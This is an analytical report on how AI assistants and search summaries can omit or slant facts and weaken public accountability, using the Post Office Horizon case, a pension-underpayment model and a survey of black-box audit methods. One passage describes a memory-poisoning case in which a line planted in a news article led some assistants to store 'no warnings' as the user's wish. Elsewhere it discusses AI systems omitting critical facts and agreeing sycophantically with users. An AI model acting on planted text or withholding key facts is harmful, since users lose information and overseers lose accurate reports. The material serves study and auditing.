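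Few experiments have varied what an AI system omits, or how it frames accurate facts, when it appears only to inform. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing omission in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the 12 results on each page, four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Some participants saw only the results, while others also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

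On a six-point scale, the benefits-only summary made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than no summary did, and the harms-only summary made them 0.40 points less favourable. The summaries were the same length and drew on the same 12 results, so the gap of nearly 0.8 points between the two groups comes from what each summary included and left out.

The results for policy are weaker, but they matter more for accountability. Leaving out the harms had no clear effect on support for restrictions (0.06 points), whereas a summary of the harms alone shifted it by 0.34 points. An AI mediator may therefore raise demands for action more by reporting a danger than it reduces them by omitting it. But participants could still read about the harms further down the page. Omission could have a larger effect on someone who gets only a chatbot's answer.

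In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of framing by having 1,912 people read factually accurate accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. The accounts came from either Wikipedia or OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's ordinary version left readers' opinions on related issues 0.10 points more liberal than Wikipedia's did. A version the researchers had deliberately given a liberal slant moved opinions by 0.21 points, and a conservative one moved them by 0.11 in the other direction, mainly among readers who were already conservative. The ordinary version is the most relevant here because nobody had asked the model to take a side. The study covered only two events and one model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other subjects.

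AI rewording can also help readers take in news they would otherwise dismiss. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that AI-edited headlines made conservatives more receptive, though the experiment did not cover whole articles.

Most other experiments study open persuasion, in which researchers tell a model to change people's minds. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 12,988 people, AI models moved opinions on immigration by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for human persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) is less clearly about persuasion. In one version of its conversations about conspiracy theories, researchers told the model to inform people and not to persuade them, but it still supplied counterarguments. These studies measure the effect of arguments that people can see, so they don't show what happens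 when a fact is missing.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often AI assistants that keep notes about their users leave important information out of their answers. When the notes were irrelevant to the question, 4–16% of answers lacked a critical item, and a stored preference for short answers made omissions more common. Such a preference can also come from text the assistant reads. In one test the assistant summarised a local news article containing a line addressed to AI systems, and Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved that line every time as the user's own wish. One such note recorded that the user did not want warnings. Two other models' answers did not change. The study did not examine what readers came to believe, but it shows how a web page could make later answers less complete without the operator or the user intending it.

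*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) offers more reassuring evidence. It supports the claim in its title, but when summaries of neutral articles did acquire a slant, it was more often towards the outlet's own leaning than away from it.

### Learning from experience and from other people

One reply is that people do not need an AI system to tell them when they are suffering. Wood learned by talking to other women that her experience was common. Falbo describes another of Fricker's cases, that of Wendy Sanford, who was depressed after giving birth in the 1960s. No newspaper or expert had explained her condition to her, and she came to understand it during 45 minutes in a women's group.

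Xu and colleagues' results partly support this reply. The benefits-only summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the subject, so prior knowledge seems to protect against an answer that leaves out the harms.

But people often notice a problem without knowing its cause or extent. Kay and colleagues recount how residents of Flint, Michigan, complained of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water soon after the city changed its supply. The authorities repeatedly dismissed them, and the crisis drew national attention only after academic researchers had found high levels of lead. People cannot see or taste lead in water, so the residents could not have settled the dispute with their own senses. Groups like Farley's also depend on people discovering that they have something in common, which is harder when each has asked a chatbot in private.

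### How much small effects matter

Another reply is that the media rarely change minds by much, and the evidence supports this. Based on Shu and colleagues' result, a randomly chosen reader of an ordinary AI summary would hold a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen reader of the Wikipedia version about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries made no difference. In King and colleagues' experiment, the balance of opinion in the posts moved by only 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles.

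The framing study's senior author, Daniel Karell, called its effects modest but said they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*. The experiment can't show whether the effects grow or fade, because participants gave their opinions straight after reading. About 60% of Americans have read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% are not sure whether they have, according to a Pew survey that Voitl and Roth cite. Even a small average effect across so many people could decide a close vote.

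Accountability also depends more on getting people to talk about a problem than on changing their minds, and the measured effects on discussion are larger. King and colleagues looked informally at a New York Times story about fracking and drinking water, which appeared when little else on the subject was in the news. Discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% for a day. This was a single story without a random comparison, but a rise like that would bring the town's wells to the council's attention.

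### AI as a source of names

The most hopeful reply is that AI systems can give people the concepts they lack. Kay and colleagues themselves suggest that chatbots could offer alternative interpretations of an experience, find similar cases in history and, with consent, share other users' experiences. If Wood described the professor's behaviour to a chatbot today, the chatbot would very probably call it sexual harassment, explain that the law forbids it and help her fill in the form. She could do this at night, at no cost and without knowing a feminist organiser. For harms that already have a name, this is a gain over what most people had before, and it would reach people who have no group to turn to.

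The gain is smaller for a harm that nobody has named yet. A model can compare it with known wrongs and might propose a good term, but a term that appears in one private answer is not a shared concept. "Sexual harassment" became useful to women in Wood's position once officials and courts recognised it too. Someone whose language hardly appears online may not get even the established names in words she would use herself.

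The operator also decides how freely the system offers such names. A cautious operator might prefer the system to call the professor's behaviour "a workplace conflict", which is accurate and unlikely to make the university complain. Wood would then have a phrase for the form, but the official could still refuse her benefits, because people are expected to put up with workplace conflicts.

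## How anomalies go unreported

Someone who can describe a harm still needs other people to accept that it happened. Her first evidence is often an anomaly, an observation that does not fit the accepted account and may indicate a fault or a wrong, such as a bill that is too high or a fourth rash in a month. Most anomalies have ordinary explanations. The few that matter reveal a problem only if people notice, believe and report them, someone connects the reports, and a body with the power to investigate does so.

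### Stopping a complaint with true answers

Suppose a software fault makes a state pension agency underpay 100 of its million pensioners by £30 a month. They all use the same AI mediator to deal with their money.

One pensioner asks the mediator to summarise her monthly statement. It answers that the agency paid her on 3 June but leaves out the amount, so she does not notice that it has fallen. Her neighbour does notice and asks why. The mediator replies that such differences usually come from a change of tax code, which is true, and he stops believing that anything is wrong. A retired nurse who wants to complain gets a postal address and a warning that replies take twelve weeks. The answer does not mention the agency's online form, and she never writes. Her brother asks whether other people have the same problem. The mediator replies that it knows of no confirmed fault. This is accurate,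 because nobody has confirmed one, but he concludes that he is the only one affected.

A few people write to the agency anyway. An official there asks the same mediator to summarise the month's complaints, and it classifies most of them as complaints about waiting times. It puts the letters about missing money under "other", and nobody investigates them.

The fault can go unreported without anyone planning to hide it. The reply about tax codes is good advice for most people who receive it. If 10,000 pensioners misread their statements each month, about 99% of those who ask about a shortfall are mistaken. A mediator that tells everyone so would be right about 99% of the time but would miss every real underpayment. A developer who counts correct answers would see an excellent record. To catch the fault, the mediator has to treat unlikely explanations as worth checking, for instance by showing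 each pensioner how to compare the payment with the published rate.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-documented case of anomalies that led to no action concerns Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. Horizon was conventional software, not AI, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu to record each branch's transactions and cash. The Post Office installed it in all branches between 1999 and early 2002. Most branches belonged to postmasters, who ran them under contract, and when Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the postmaster liable.

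Many of these losses did not exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the former judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses and gains. Williams was also satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this. Yet for years the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams has left the detailed evidence for later volumes, which the inquiry plans to publish together after the people he criticises have had a chance to respond. In mid-November 2026, only the first volume was out.

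Postmasters noticed the problem and began to complain almost as soon as Horizon reached the branches. Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a village post office in Oxfordshire, called the helpdesk 256 times about transactions and balances before her suspension in 2008. She has always said she got no meaningful help.

The complaints failed because the Post Office did not accept them or tell postmasters that others had complained. Martin Griffiths, a postmaster in Ellesmere Port, began to see unexplained shortfalls in about 2009. His family said he was made to feel that he was the only person with balancing problems, and many other postmasters who had called the helpdesk said the same of their own treatment. His sister told him about a campaign group of postmasters with similar losses, but by then he was too depressed to respond. He took his own life in 2013. Williams presented such cases as the accounts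 of those affected and has not yet made findings about each one, but so many similar accounts are hard to dismiss.

Repayments and guilty pleas also hid evidence of faults in Horizon. A postmaster who repaid a shortfall left a record that made the loss look real. Griffiths's parents contributed their entire savings, about £62,000, to his repayments. Postmasters accused of theft often had to choose between risking prison at trial and pleading guilty to false accounting, which usually carried a lighter sentence. Williams had little doubt that many lawyers recommended the plea. A court that accepts a guilty plea has no reason to test the software, so each plea, like each repayment, would have looked like further proof that Horizon worked.

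By the inquiry's estimate, UK courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Around 10,000 people are now eligible for financial redress.

The complaints did not come together in public until May 2009, when the trade publication Computer Weekly told the stories of seven postmasters. By September, postmasters had formed an action group, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. About 555 of them later sued together. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was at fault, but in 2019 a High Court judge accepted their main contentions. Holding individuals accountable has taken even longer. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported that, as of May 2026, police had interviewed 13 of 53 people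 of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

### The presumption that computers work

The law made these anomalies harder to prove. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that criminal courts in England and Wales presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. An earlier law required proof that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government. The repeal came in 1999, the year the Post Office began installing Horizon. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Commission's conclusions were incorrect.

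A defendant may challenge the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to succeed is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. A postmaster could see that the cash in the safe did not match the figure on the screen, but she had no access to Fujitsu's records of known faults.

The government took evidence on reform from January to April 2025. In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and required courts to satisfy themselves that computer evidence was reliable if someone challenged it on reasonable grounds. Baroness Chakrabarti, who proposed the amendment, withdrew it after the minister responded, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the postmasters, understood that the minister wanted to act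 through the rules of criminal procedure. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but called it absurd to keep the presumption itself.

Ministers worry that computers now produce so much evidence that it would be unworkable to prove each computer reliable. The amendment addressed much of that concern, because courts could still have admitted evidence that nobody challenged. Other countries manage with stricter rules. According to a letter from the minister that Arbuthnot described to the House, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols.

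According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how a person could contest a computer fault without proper access to the system. She thought the presumption was even harder to defend now that AI systems produce plausible falsehoods. A pensioner who disputed an AI system's record of what it had told her would be in much the same position as a postmaster who disputed Horizon's figures.

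### How far the comparison with AI goes

Horizon kept accounts and did not choose sources or compose answers for the public. The assurances that nothing was wrong came from people, some of whom knew better. The scandal is therefore not evidence that AI mediators hide faults, or of how often they might. It does show what can happen when one organisation controls the records, receives the complaints and has money at stake. The Post Office kept a fault that many people had noticed from being accepted as real for almost twenty years, in a country with a free press and independent courts.

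The operator of a central mediator would control the records and receive the complaints about its own system. Users who complained would be better off than the postmasters in some ways. They could keep a copy of every answer, few of them would risk prosecution, and they could try another assistant if a good one remained, whereas a postmaster had to use Horizon to run a branch. But the postmasters had the advantage of all using the same software and being able to express the problem as a sum in pounds. Users of an AI mediator may all get different answers, so they would have nothing as definite to compare.

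### When each person sees a private version

In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2021) describe this loss of comparison in targeted advertising. Everyone who passes a billboard sees the same advertisement, so a person it would never fool can complain on behalf of those it might. An online advertisement for a ruinous loan may appear only to people in debt, each of whom sees it without knowing who else has seen it or what other people see instead. Milano and colleagues call this isolation epistemic fragmentation.

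They argued that teaching consumers to be alert would not be enough, and neither would monitoring by platforms or regulators. Even a sophisticated consumer is vulnerable when she has nobody to compare notes with, and platforms and regulators do not know the circumstances that make a particular advertisement harmful to a particular person.

The argument also applies to AI answers, perhaps more strongly, because a chatbot can write a new answer for every user, while an advertiser prepares a limited number of versions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that chatbots tend to agree with the people they talk to, which privately reinforces each user's existing view. For example, if a pensioner suspects that she has misread her statement, the chatbot may agree with her.

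To complain as a group, people need to know the facts and also know that the others know them. Suppose the accounts of five postmasters show false shortfalls, and they can afford a lawsuit only if all five join. An official writes privately to each of them that four others have the same problem. Each postmaster now knows that she is not alone, but not whether the others have been told. If they still think they are alone, they will not sue and she would bear the cost by herself, so each of them waits.

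A meeting of all five solves this. Each hears about the shortfalls, sees the others hear about them, and knows that the others have seen her hear. The shortfalls are then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of them, knows that the others know, and so on. A published article works similarly, because its readers know that others can read it too. Postmasters formed their group four months after the Computer Weekly article, though this does not prove that the article was the cause.

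If an AI mediator privately and truthfully told every pensioner about the others, it would do no more than the official's letters. It would need to send them all to the same public page, where they could see one another's reports.

### How many reports it takes

In the pension example, whether the agency opens an inquiry can depend on the share of affected people who report. Suppose it opens one once it has three reports that it recognises as the same fault. If 10% of the 100 affected pensioners report, the agency can expect ten reports, but it can expect only one if the mediator persuades people that the error is theirs and the share falls to 1%.

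The actual number will vary around that average. When many people each have a small chance of reporting, the Poisson distribution gives a good approximation. With an average of λ (lambda) reports, the probability of exactly k reports is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. An inquiry fails to open if there are zero, one or two reports, so the chance that it opens is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2).

With λ = 10, the bracket equals 61 and e^(−10) is about 0.000045, so the chance of an inquiry is about 99.7%. When the mediator cuts reporting to a tenth, λ = 1, the bracket equals 2.5 and e^(−1) is about 0.368, so the chance falls to about 8%.

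The calculation assumes that the pensioners decide independently, but a central mediator influences them all at once. Suppose its latest update leads it either to blame all its users, so that 1% report, or to take them all seriously, so that 19% do. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is still ten reports, but the chance of an inquiry drops to 54%. If the pensioners were instead spread across many mediators, half of which blamed their users, the chance would return to 99.7%.

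Reports also have to reach the same place. If the ten expected reports go at random to twenty local offices that never compare files, there is only about a one in four chance that any office will receive three or more.

| Situation | Expected reports | Chance of an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 10% report to one office | 10 | 99.7% |
| 1% report to one office | 1 | 8% |
| One mediator discourages everyone or no one, with equal chance | 10 | 54% |
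| 10% report, spread over 20 separate offices | 10 | 25% |

A mediator that encourages everyone to complain creates a different problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that officials have long treated a well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and has taken trouble, but AI lets people produce such letters with almost no effort. Suppose pensioners who have misread their statements send in an average of two reports a month that look just like the real ones. The agency would then open a needless inquiry in about a third of the months without a fault. Raising its threshold from three reports to seven would cut this to less than 1% of those months. The agency would still catch the real fault 95% of the time if 10% of its victims reported, but only 3% of the time if 1% did. A mediator that discourages complaints therefore does more harm when the agency receives more mistaken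 reports.

Horizon would have passed any such threshold early, since 256 calls came from one branch alone. A low reporting rate cannot explain why an organisation ignores a common fault, though it can explain why a rare one stays hidden.

### When the checkers use the same system

Journalists, officials and auditors can normally catch problems that the public misses, but they are less likely to do so if they rely on the same mediator. If a reporter hears from one underpaid pensioner and asks the mediator whether there are others, the reporter will also read that there is no confirmed fault.

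Politicians and officials already use chatbots in their work, but outsiders can see little of how they use them. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Germany and Switzerland, collected the evidence. New Scientist magazine used a freedom of information request to obtain seven questions that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. In one, he asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, a subject on which he made policy. The government rejected wider requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day using AI chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had used no chatbots in his role as minister.

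The officials who advise ministers use the same few products. The UK's Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for the rules on computer evidence, arranged to give ChatGPT to 2,500 civil servants. AlgorithmWatch warns that apparent agreement among officials may only mean that they asked similar chatbots similar questions. In a small test, it asked language models which policy the evidence most strongly supported and varied which German politician the answer was for. In one case, switching from a centre-left to a centre-right politician reversed the answer. This did not happen every time, but it suggests that a minister could receive a slanted reading of the evidence because an aide mentioned who it was for.

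The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced in July 2026 that police in England and Wales would also use AI to review and summarise evidence, with the aim of extending the summarising tools to all forces in 2027. The case for this is strong because an average fraud case contains more than four million documents, too many for any team to read closely. But *Disclosure's Black Box*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, warns that a system told to look for knowledge of a fraud may find every message containing the word "scheme" and miss a dull email that would clear the accused. In a case like Horizon, that email might be an engineer's note about a known bug.

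Courts can also lose evidence through their own software, and a judge cannot ask about a document that the system does not show. Solicitors Journal refers to the cover-up of a fault in the courts service's IT that made evidence disappear or appear lost.

These examples show that the people who are supposed to check are starting to depend on tools that the public also uses, while ministers' own prompts remain mostly secret. They don't prove that any official has missed a scandal because of a chatbot.

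### What a central mediator could see

The best argument for a central mediator is that it could spot the pattern before anyone else. All 100 underpaid pensioners might ask it about the missing £30, including the 90 or 99 who never complain to the agency. Its operator would then see 100 nearly identical questions in the same month, more than enough to pass any sensible threshold, whereas if the pensioners were spread evenly over a hundred small assistants, each company would see only one.

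The Post Office case shows that an organisation can see complaints and still not disclose the faults behind them. Its helpdesk heard from postmasters all over the country, and Fujitsu employees knew of the faults, but neither organisation told the postmasters. Capture, an earlier branch program, was also faulty. According to Lord Beamish in the March 2026 debate, the Post Office at first said it had no information on Capture, and campaigners had to reconstruct how it worked with help from people who came forward.

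An operator would report a pattern only if someone there looked for it, had somewhere to send it, and expected silence to do more harm to the operator than disclosure. When the fault belongs to a pension agency, the operator has little reason to hide it, but also little reason to look for it. It may also fear that reporting the fault would draw privacy complaints or upset a government that buys its products. When the fault is its own, the operator has the same reasons to keep quiet that the Post Office had. A legal duty to report, protection for employees who speak up, and an outside body able to search the same pooled questions would each make it harder for the operator to stay silent.

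Detecting a fault from many users' conversations is technically feasible. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that summarises conversations with Claude, removes personal details and groups similar ones, so that staff can see patterns without reading individual chats. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that were using Claude to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation had broken the rules, and the abuse was visible only across accounts. An underpayment spread over 100 pensioners would have to be detected in the same way. But Anthropic was looking for misuse by its customers, which it had its own reasons to stop. No operator appears to have announced finding a fault in a public institution through its users' questions and warning the people affected.

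Incident databases pool reports outside the companies. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020. It groups reports of the same event so that a developer or regulator can see whether a failure has happened before. Most of its entries come from news coverage, so it would contain little about the pensioners until a journalist had found several of them.

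## How outsiders can test for suppression

Anyone can ask a chatbot questions and read its answers, but it is harder to tell what an answer left out. Researchers call a test that uses only a system's inputs and outputs a black-box audit. Every such audit needs a baseline, meaning something to compare the answers with. To reveal omissions, the baseline must be more complete than the answers.

### What to compare an answer with

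Political subjects have no agreed neutral answer that could serve as the baseline. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that what looks neutral from one cultural or ideological position looks biased from another, and proposes that developers aim to approximate neutrality. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) suggested a way to measure how close they come. Stray defines a neutral answer to a disputed question as one that wins as much approval as possible from the opposing groups, and about the same amount from each. In a test with 7,434 people, who gave 208,152 ratings, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not.

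Approval of a system's answers is a poor test for suppression. Both the water utility and residents who have never heard of the solvent in their wells may be happy with an answer about old pipes.

Auditors therefore compare answers with each other or with a written record. In the town with the contaminated wells, an auditor could ask about the plating plant and then about a similar plant with a different owner. She could also ask the same question in two languages, in two different months, or of several assistants. If she has the inspector's readings, she can check whether the answer includes them. Only this last check can reveal a fact that is missing from every answer. If an assistant never mentions solvent at any plant, comparing its answers about two plants will show no difference.

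### Asking on behalf of different parties

Voting advice suits this kind of test because the auditor can decide in advance which party belongs in the answer. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, a French chatbot. The authority wrote 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked every chatbot how a person with each profile should vote. It compared the results with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that match voters to parties through about 30 questions.

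The chatbots recommended either Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom or the Green Left–Labour alliance in 56% of cases, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) reported in *Fact check*. The profiles covered at least eleven parties evenly, so those two together should have come first less than a fifth of the time. One chatbot chose them in over 80% of cases, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025). Four parties, including the Christian Democrats, hardly ever appeared, even when a profile matched their positions perfectly.

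This is good evidence that the chatbots left out parties that belonged in the answer, but it does not show why. The authority thought the fault lay in how chatbots work and saw no deliberate bias, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. A secret order to hide the Christian Democrats could also have produced the same numbers.

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) took 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election and told Gemini 3 Flash only what each person thought about taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. Their baseline was a formula that picks the party with the smallest total distance from the voter across the issues, with each distance multiplied by the issue's importance to that voter. The parties' positions came from expert ratings.

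Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's for just under 70% of voters. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and almost never recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Yet for a slim majority of voters, Gemini's choice was closer to their views than the party they had voted for. A system can therefore help most of its users while almost never recommending two of the parties. The formula uses only three issues, though, so some of the disagreement may come from its limits.

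### Changing the language, the date or the system

The effects of language and location on search answers are hard to tell apart, since people in Japan mostly search in Japanese. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers ran 120 health searches in English as if from each of 11 countries, then repeated them in the local language for four of those countries. Comparing English and Japanese answers within Japan shows the effect of language, while comparing English answers from Japan and Nigeria shows the effect of location. Repeating a search in the same country often gave an identical answer, so chance explains little of the variation.

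For *AI chatbot accountability in the age of algorithmic gatekeeping* (2025), Kuai, Brantner and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in five languages. They found that its accuracy, the sources it used and how it credited them differed significantly between languages. Voters could therefore have received better or worse information depending on the language they asked in.

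In a larger test at Stanford University, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots with web search switched on. The questions covered reporting by six regional BBC services over 14 days in February 2026, with 150 questions drawn from each day's reporting. Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. The Hindi questions came from different articles, so they may have been harder, but the chatbots' citations suggest another cause. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and so missed details that only local journalists had reported, which can happen without anyone suppressing a story.

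To detect changes over time, an auditor has to ask the same questions each time. For *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Aral, Li and Zuo sent Google the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, with locations set across 243 countries. Google's AI Overviews answered 1% of the Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025. In the seven countries that already had AI Overviews in 2024, the share of all health queries they answered rose by only 42% over the same period, so Google very probably changed something specific to Covid. Google announced no such change to users.

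Aral and colleagues linked the change to an order President Trump signed in January 2025 ending federal efforts against misinformation online, and wrote that exposure jumped "almost overnight". They had only one set of results from each year, which cannot support that claim. The change could have come months before or after the order, for reasons unrelated to politics.

Repeating the same questions daily shows much more precisely when an answer changed. It also helps an auditor tell a lasting omission from a temporary error, which is impossible after asking only once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support, but some presented outdated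 rules as current or gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Comparing systems is easy and works best when one of them refuses openly. In the two weeks before the UK election of July 2024, ChatGPT generally answered questions about the election while Gemini often declined to, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. A difference between two systems doesn't show which one is at fault.

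### Checking answers against documented facts

For the best-known audit of AI news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC recruited 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 common questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers. According to DW, one of the broadcasters, they did not know which assistant had written each answer.

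The broadcasters found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, about twice as many as any other assistant. In the BBC's own sample, the figure fell to 37%, from 51% in a similar test it had run months earlier. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish research body repeated the test with similar results. The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because they compete with these assistants for readers. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which ordinary users seldom do and which probably made sourcing problems more frequent.

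The figure most relevant to suppression is that the journalists found a significant lack of context in 14% of the answers, which could leave a non-expert reader with an incomplete or misleading picture. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, so if they withheld information, they did so mostly within their answers.

Newer systems make fewer factual errors. In the Stanford test, four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 95.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85.0%. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options for one day's questions, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 points. Over 70% of all errors occurred because the system found the wrong source or none.

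These scores are weak evidence about omissions, because every question named the thing it was about. A chatbot that can pick the right solvent level from five options can find the inspector's readings, but it might still leave them out when a resident asks whether the water is safe. To detect suppression, an auditor has to ask a vague question, as a resident would, and check whether the answer includes the specific fact.

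Lists of known falsehoods have a similar weakness, because a system could avoid repeating any of them and still never volunteer an awkward truth. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, which used questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots avoided repeating the stories better than search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

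On corruption or disputed history, testers may have no settled list to work from. MJRC's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* relied instead on human experts in 15 countries, who scored answers for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. The baseline is then the experts' own judgment, so readers have to trust the choice of experts. Readers have to take even more on trust when an AI model does the scoring. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the startup Forum AI asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions and graded the answers with its own AI model. It concluded that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

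### Following the sources

An auditor can also ignore the wording of the answers and record which websites they cite. If the inspectorate's site is cited in 40 answers about tap water in March and none in April, something has changed. Analytics firms used this method to notice that Reddit had disappeared from ChatGPT's citations. The method is easy to automate, and the auditor doesn't have to judge what a fair answer is.

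Automated tests that count a chatbot's links to news outlets need care. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes how Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for Quebec's top five news stories every day for a month. They gave 839 links to news sources. Only 311 led to an article, and 142 of those articles fully matched what the chatbot had written. A program that counted links would have credited outlets for hundreds of stories that the reader could not open.

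Outsiders also can't tell what an answer contains from its sources. An assistant might cite the inspectorate for its opening hours but leave out the readings. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Baidu's AI answers in Chinese drew on fewer websites than Google's and relied on them more heavily. It concluded that researchers should measure the similarity of answers and the choice of sources separately, because neither measure can replace the other.

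Two good studies disagree on whether Google's AI Overviews cite more reliable sources than ordinary search results do. Aral and colleagues sorted websites into credibility classes and found that AI Overviews cited more low-credibility sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) scored websites from 0 to 1, based on ratings by experts and the public. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for links on the first page of results, but nearly 40% of the cited links and over half of the first-page links had no score. The studies used different queries, years and scales, so both may be right about what they measured.

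The choice of queries matters just as much. Aral and colleagues found that Google answered 67% of their US queries with an AI Overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sent 55,393 trending searches from March to April 2026 and got one for 13.7%. In the comparison with Baidu, the figure was about 97%. Much of this gap comes from what the researchers typed. Half of the trending searches were about sports, and many were only two or three words long. Trending searches phrased as questions got an AI Overview 64.7% of the time.

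Political searches produced an AI Overview only 7.5% of the time. Google says it limits these overviews on sensitive topics but does not publish the criteria.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. They found that 11% lacked support, mostly because the cited pages did not mention the claim. This check detects claims that a system adds to its sources. Suppression is the reverse, where the answer omits a fact that the source contains, and hardly anyone has measured it on a large scale.

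### Answers that real users received

All these audits used questions that researchers sent. A pensioner with two years of chat history may get different answers to the same questions. To find out, researchers can ask volunteers to donate their conversations, either through a browser add-on that copies each answer or by exporting their history from the service. The researchers remove names and private details, then compare the answers given to people who asked about the same thing.

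Donated answers are the only outside evidence of how personalisation affects real people, and they can reveal subjects that researchers would not have thought to ask about. But volunteers tend to be younger and more interested in technology than the public, and people rarely donate their most private questions, which may include those about health or debt. People also seldom phrase a question the same way, so differences between their answers may come from the wording. A sensible compromise is to collect real questions and ask them again under controlled conditions, as Waight and colleagues did with questions that users had asked ChatGPT in Chinese.

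### Whether everyone gets the same system

Suppose residents suspect that an assistant gives their town a different model from the one it gives the capital. Comparing one answer from each place can't settle the question, because a language model words its answers differently each time. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical problem. An auditor asks the same question, say, 50 times in each place and calculates how much the two sets of answers differ. One simple way to judge the result is to split all 100 answers randomly into two equal sets, thousands of times. If the original sets differ more from each other than 95% of the random pairs do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

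Researchers designed such tests for developers who pay for access to a model and want to check that they are getting it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used one of these tests on three unofficial resellers. One reseller's answers, sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, were statistically different from those of the official models. According to the paper, passing the test would not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the questions asked.

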